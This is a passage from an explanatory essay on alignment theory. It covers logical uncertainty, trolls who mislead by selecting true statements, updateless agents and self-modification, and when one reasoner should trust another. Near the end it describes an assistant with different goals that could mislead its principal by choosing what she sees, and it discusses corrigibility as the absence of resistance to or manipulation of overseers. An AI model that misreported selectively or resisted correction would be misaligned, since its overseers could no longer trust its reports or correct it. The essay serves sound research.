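Suppose her credence in A is 0.5 and her credence in B given A is 0.4. Her credence is then 0.2 in "A and B" and 0.3 in "A and not B". Learning "if A, then B" rules out "A and not B", so her credence in A drops to 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29. Demski compares this to someone who loses confidence in the axiom of choice, a principle of set theory, on hearing that it implies the Banach–Tarski paradox. The paradox is that one can cut a ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the same size.

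The troll can always find a suitable B. If her credence given A were above 1/2 for every theorem, it would be below 1/2 for every sentence that arithmetic refutes, since the negation of such a sentence is a theorem. A program could then separate the theorems from the refutable sentences by calculating her credences, and no program can do that. Her new credences are also computable, so the troll can do this again. Ten rounds reduce a credence of 1/2 in A to less than 1 in 1,000. He can then raise her credence again with theorems of the form "if not A, then B".

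The basic proof for conditionalizers excludes her mistake because it requires the possible pieces of evidence to form a partition. Here they don't, since "if A, then B" and "if not A, then B" are both true and she might have seen either. She learned that someone showed her "if A, then B", but she conditionalized only on the conditional itself. If she also considers B 40% likely when A is false, then seeing "if not A, then B" as well would return her credence in A to 0.5, so the troll's success depends on his leaving it out.

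Demski worries less about hostile trolls than about how a mathematician searches for proofs. A mathematician decides which proofs to look for, and an unlucky order could mislead her just as a troll could. Her credence can go badly wrong even in a provable claim before she sees the proof, so the harm isn't limited to claims that nobody can ever settle.

*An Untrollable Mathematician* (Demski 2018) presents a remedy by Sam Eisenstat. The mathematician imagines that nature announces true sentences one at a time. Nature draws each sentence at random from a fixed distribution μ, which gives every sentence positive probability, and discards any draw that contradicts earlier announcements by the rules for "and", "or" and "not". When she sees her nth theorem, she conditionalizes on its being the nth announcement. Exactly one sentence is the nth announcement, so her possible evidence now forms a partition.

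This limits what a troll can do. As long as the announcements so far leave A open, nature announces A next with a probability of at least μ(A), so her credence in A can't fall below μ(A). For the same reason, it can't rise above 1 − μ(not A). Her credences also converge to limits that depend only on which sentences she eventually sees, not on their order.

The protection is weak for most sentences. A reader of *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated* pointed out that the probabilities in μ sum to 1, so only finitely many sentences can have a probability above any given level. Fewer than 100 can have more than 0.01. If μ gives A and its negation one in a million each, a troll might still move the mathematician's credence in A almost all the way from 0 to 1. She also keeps expecting nature to draw the next theorem from μ, however one-sided the earlier ones have been. The remedy makes her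 evidence a partition by assuming that it comes from a source that may be nothing like the real one.

### Changing one's mind without conditionalizing

Logical inductors resist trolls too, but they don't conditionalize. In 2020 Demski defended giving up conditionalization in general, using Jeffrey's term "radical probabilism" for the view.

Conditionalization applies only when experience makes a person certain of some sentence. Suppose the agent from the rain example hears tonight's forecast over a bad phone line and ends up 80% confident that it was "wet". She cannot conditionalize on the forecast because she isn't certain what it was. Under Jeffrey's rule, she keeps her old credences in rain given each forecast and weights them by her new credences in the two forecasts. Her credence in rain becomes 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.52.

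Radical probabilism also allows the conditional credences to change. Without hearing anything new, someone who thinks about how the station makes its forecasts may decide that "wet" is weaker evidence than she had supposed. But one of the old betting arguments still applies and limits these changes.

Goldstein gave that argument for the expectation form. His bookmaker needs to know only the agent's present credence and her expectation of tonight's, whereas the argument for conditionalization requires her to know beforehand how she will respond to each forecast. She may therefore change her mind without following any rule, but she must not expect her credence to rise or fall on average. The phone call meets this condition if she is equally likely to end up 80% confident of "wet" or 80% confident of "dry". Her credence in rain will then be either 0.52 or 0.28, which average to her present 0.40.

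Critics objected that this argument, too, assumes the bookmaker knows how she will update. That seems wrong for the ban on predictable change, since he uses only prices that she quotes today. The objection is stronger against another of Demski's claims, that her credences should eventually settle down, because a trader who profits from endless swings has to know that they will continue. But the same conclusion follows without the trader if she never expects her credences to drift, whatever has happened so far. They then form a martingale, and she can be certain that a martingale confined between 0 and 1 will converge.

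The expectation form of the reflection principle survives, but it still has the weaknesses that the prankster and flying-drug examples exposed. Radical probabilism allows more kinds of change to count as learning, but the agent must still judge whether a particular change does.

### An agent with no reason to modify itself

An agent may not want its later self to decide, even if that self's credences are trustworthy. Demski and colleagues illustrate this with counterfactual mugging. Omega, a perfect predictor of people's choices, tosses a fair coin. On heads, Omega asks you for $10. On tails, Omega pays you $100, but only if you would have handed over the $10 on heads. Before the toss, being someone who would pay has an expected value of 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45. Once you have seen heads, paying just loses you $10. Your earlier self would therefore like to bind you, as Ulysses had his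 crew bind him, although your later beliefs are accurate and your aims haven't changed. Good's theorem doesn't help, because Omega's payment depends on how you would use the evidence.

Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai introduced in 2009, removes this conflict. The agent makes every decision using its original credences. When it observes o, it chooses the response a that maximizes E0(utility | I respond to o with a), so on heads it pays the $10.

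In a later version, the agent uses a single calculation to choose a complete policy, which specifies a response to every possible observation. It is easy to prove that this agent never strictly prefers to modify itself if its utility depends only on outward behaviour, because any policy that involves self-modification is then worth exactly as much as one that behaves the same way without it. Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because the calculation settles everything in advance, leaving no later decision to trust.

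Their main theorem concerns the original version, which chooses one response at a time. Let m be a self-modifying action that is available at observation o and forces the agent to respond to a different observation, o′, with b. Let m* be an action that looks the same from the outside but changes nothing inside the agent, such as a robot's pretending to solder its own circuits. The theorem has five assumptions:

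- Limited Self-Modification: each self-modifying action fixes exactly one response, to some other observation, and that response is not another self-modification.
- Fine-Grained Fairness: m has the same expected utility as the combination of m* at o and b at o′. It makes no difference whether the agent does b freely or because of a modification.
- Faith in Joint Argmax: of all the pairs of responses to o and o′, one has the highest expected utility. If the agent supposes only that its response to o′ will come from the best pair, whichever that is, it expects to do at least as well as the best pair by choosing its response to o.
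- Action Coordination: the agent is certain that the response to o′ that looks best on its own is also the one in the best pair.
- Knowledge of Decision Procedure: the agent is certain that it will give whichever response maximizes expected utility, though it need not know which response that is.

The proof compares m with the best ordinary response to o, where "ordinary" means involving no self-modification. The first member of each pair used in the proof is an ordinary response to o.

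1. By Limited Self-Modification and Fine-Grained Fairness, m is worth the same as m* together with b.
2. That pair is worth no more than the best pair.
3. By Faith in Joint Argmax, the best pair is worth no more than the best ordinary response to o, on the supposition that the response to o′ will come from the best pair.
4. By Action Coordination, the agent can replace this supposition with another, that it will respond to o′ with whatever looks best there.
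5. By Knowledge of Decision Procedure, the agent is already certain of that, so it can drop the supposition. Hence m is worth no more than the best ordinary response to o.

For example, in the umbrella decision, leaving the choice until after the forecast had an expected cost of $2.50. If the agent could force herself tonight to take the umbrella after a wet forecast, the expected cost would be the same, because she would have taken it anyway. Forcing herself to leave it at home would raise the cost to $4. She therefore gains nothing by binding herself in advance.

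Action Coordination rules out cases like this one. An agent gets two tries, and on each it must press either a red or a green button. It knows which try it is on but can't remember its earlier choice. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and otherwise nothing. Suppose its prior credence that it presses green on the other try is 0.2. Pressing green has an expected value of $2 and pressing red $4, so it presses red. But if it could press green now and force itself to press green next time, it would be sure of $10, so it would strictly prefer to modify itself.

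The theorem lets an agent trust choices that it can't predict, as Vingean reflection requires. But Demski and colleagues concede that Faith in Joint Argmax comes close to violating this requirement. The agent need not know what it will do, but it must either know or overestimate how good its choice will be. They compare this to knowing how strong your next chess move will be before you find it. The assumptions also refer to expectations about the agent's own expectations, which raises the problems of self-reference that Christiano and colleagues studied in 2013. In effect, the theorem describes a logically omniscient agent with a coherent prior.

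An unsigned manuscript, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, points out that the proof uses Faith in Joint Argmax only once, at step 3, so small failures of the assumption have limited effects. If the agent underestimates the value of its future choice by at most ε, and the other assumptions hold exactly, then it values any self-modification at most ε more than remaining unchanged.

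Limited Self-Modification is also severe, since it excludes an agent that rewrites its whole program. Demski and colleagues expect that others can weaken it considerably but not remove it for agents that learn, because no agent can observe all the consequences of a permanent change to itself in a finite time. In further work in 2025, Demski gave every action some chance of disrupting the agent's later reasoning, instead of treating self-modification as a special class of actions with guaranteed effects.

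### Doing without omniscience

Replacing the omniscient agent with a logical inductor is the obvious next step, but an updateless agent relies on its earliest credences, and the inductor's can be arbitrarily bad for any finite number of days. The agent therefore needs to use what it later works out without bringing back the conflict that updateless decision theory removed.

Demski and colleagues use another version of Omega's game to explain what they want. The coin now has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely, and you see some practice tosses first. If, on tails, Omega considers only what you would have done after the practice tosses you actually saw, you should estimate the bias from those tosses and pay unless the probability of heads is above 10/11. If Omega instead averages over all the practice tosses you might have seen, you should pay regardless of which ones you saw, because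 for any given series, a policy of paying gains $50 on average and costs at most $10. An updateless agent should therefore act as if it had updated whenever its choice doesn't affect how it fares in the situations its evidence rules out. Nobody has yet worked out what should count as the evidence when the uncertainty is about mathematics.

Eisenstat proposed that the evidence is the inductor's own next list of prices. Let Pn(A) be the agent's credence in A on day n, and let Q be a possible list of prices for day n + 1, with Q(A) its price for A. Eisenstat requires that

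Pn(A | tomorrow's prices are Q) = Q(A).

This is the conditional form of the reflection principle, applied to all of tomorrow's credences together. Eisenstat also requires the expectation form, in which Pn(A) equals the probability-weighted average of Q(A) over the possible lists. The agent then changes its mind each day by conditionalizing on the new prices. A sentence that describes a complete list of prices is too long for the inductor to have priced already, so the agent can choose its credences in such sentences to fit these requirements and remain a logical inductor.

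This design requires the reflection principle, whereas *Logical Induction* proves approximate versions of it. Requiring it establishes little, because an agent could meet the requirements by being certain that tomorrow's prices will be the same as today's, which is almost always false. Demski and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that further conditions would let an updateless agent of this kind trust its later decisions. One is that its expectation of a sum must equal the sum of its expectations of the terms. Another is that an agent confident that something holds for every number must be at least as confident that it holds for each particular number.

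### When one inductor should trust another

Demski has since turned to agents that do update. According to *Abram Demski*, a description of his research stream at the AI safety fellowship MATS, the aim is to model something closer to what happens at leading AI companies. One logical inductor represents human progress in science and philosophy, another represents the progress of AI, and the question is when the human inductor should trust the AI inductor.

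Demski adapts total trust so that the human inductor trusts the other if it would prefer to make its decisions with the other's credences. The results of Dorst and colleagues assume finitely many possibilities and credences that obey the probability axioms. A logical inductor meets neither condition on any given day, so a version for inductors needs its own proof. In 2026 Demski and Anson Berns used AI models to produce many candidate results, both positive and negative, and verified them with the proof checker Lean. Lean guarantees that a formal statement follows from its assumptions, but it doesn't check whether the statement matches the corresponding claim in English, and several times they differed. Demski was still working through the results by hand, so general conditions for trust between inductors are best treated as conjectures for now.

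The human inductor can learn how far to rely on the other inductor's credences on questions that a theorem prover eventually settles, by comparing past credences with the answers. Moral and philosophical questions may never have an answer to check against. Demski hopes to cover these questions too, since people have to give AI systems feedback about morality while unsure about it themselves. The model also leaves out cases like Alice's promotion, in which a prediction affects what it predicts, and cases like Omega's game.

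Trusting a delegate's credences is equivalent to delegating decisions to it only if the delegate uses those credences to serve the delegator's goals. Suppose the agent with the umbrella lets an assistant decide after the forecast whether to take it. The assistant's credence in rain will be 0.6 or 0.2, exactly as the forecast warrants, so she can satisfy the reflection principle towards it. But the assistant treats getting wet as a cost of $4, when to her it is $10. Even after a wet forecast, it expects getting wet to cost only 0.6 × $4 = $2.40, so it never takes the umbrella, which costs $3. By her own valuation, she expects to lose $4 if she delegates, $3 if she decides now, and $2.50 if she waits for the forecast and decides for herself. She should therefore ask the assistant for its credences but make the decision herself.

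Even that is safe only if the assistant reports its credences honestly and doesn't select what she sees. The troll misled the mathematician using only true statements, by choosing which ones to show her. An assistant whose goals differed from hers could do the same, and it would be harder to resist if it knew much more mathematics than she did.

Giving the delegate an explicit goal can also fail. Demski and Garrabrant discuss Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what people care about once they use it as a target. In one example, the true values of the options follow a bell curve with a variance of 1, but the measured value is equally likely to be 10 too high or 10 too low. A delegate that maximizes the measured value will prefer an option worth −1 that scores 9 to an option worth 2 that scores −8. A delegate that knows how the errors arise can correct for them, since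 a score of 9 almost certainly means −1 plus 10. But this correction is reliable only if the delegate's model of the errors is right.

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer design requires less knowledge of the errors. A quantilizer picks at random from the best-looking fraction f of a set of options that people already trust on average. If the average error across the whole set is at most c, the expected overestimate of the chosen option is at most c/f. For example, if the average error is at most 1 cent and the quantilizer picks from the top 1%, the expected overestimate is at most $1. But Demski and Garrabrant note that a quantilizer has no particular reason to build successors that are also quantilizers. So an agent that is reasonably safe to delegate to may itself delegate to one that isn't.

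Demski and colleagues suggest treating corrigibility, an AI system's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down, as a case in which the system trusts its human overseers. It would then have no preference for changing their decisions, whether by resisting or manipulating them. Their theorem doesn't establish this, because its proof assumes the agent is certain that the later decision will follow the agent's own decision procedure and serve its own goals. An AI system can't be certain of either about its overseers.
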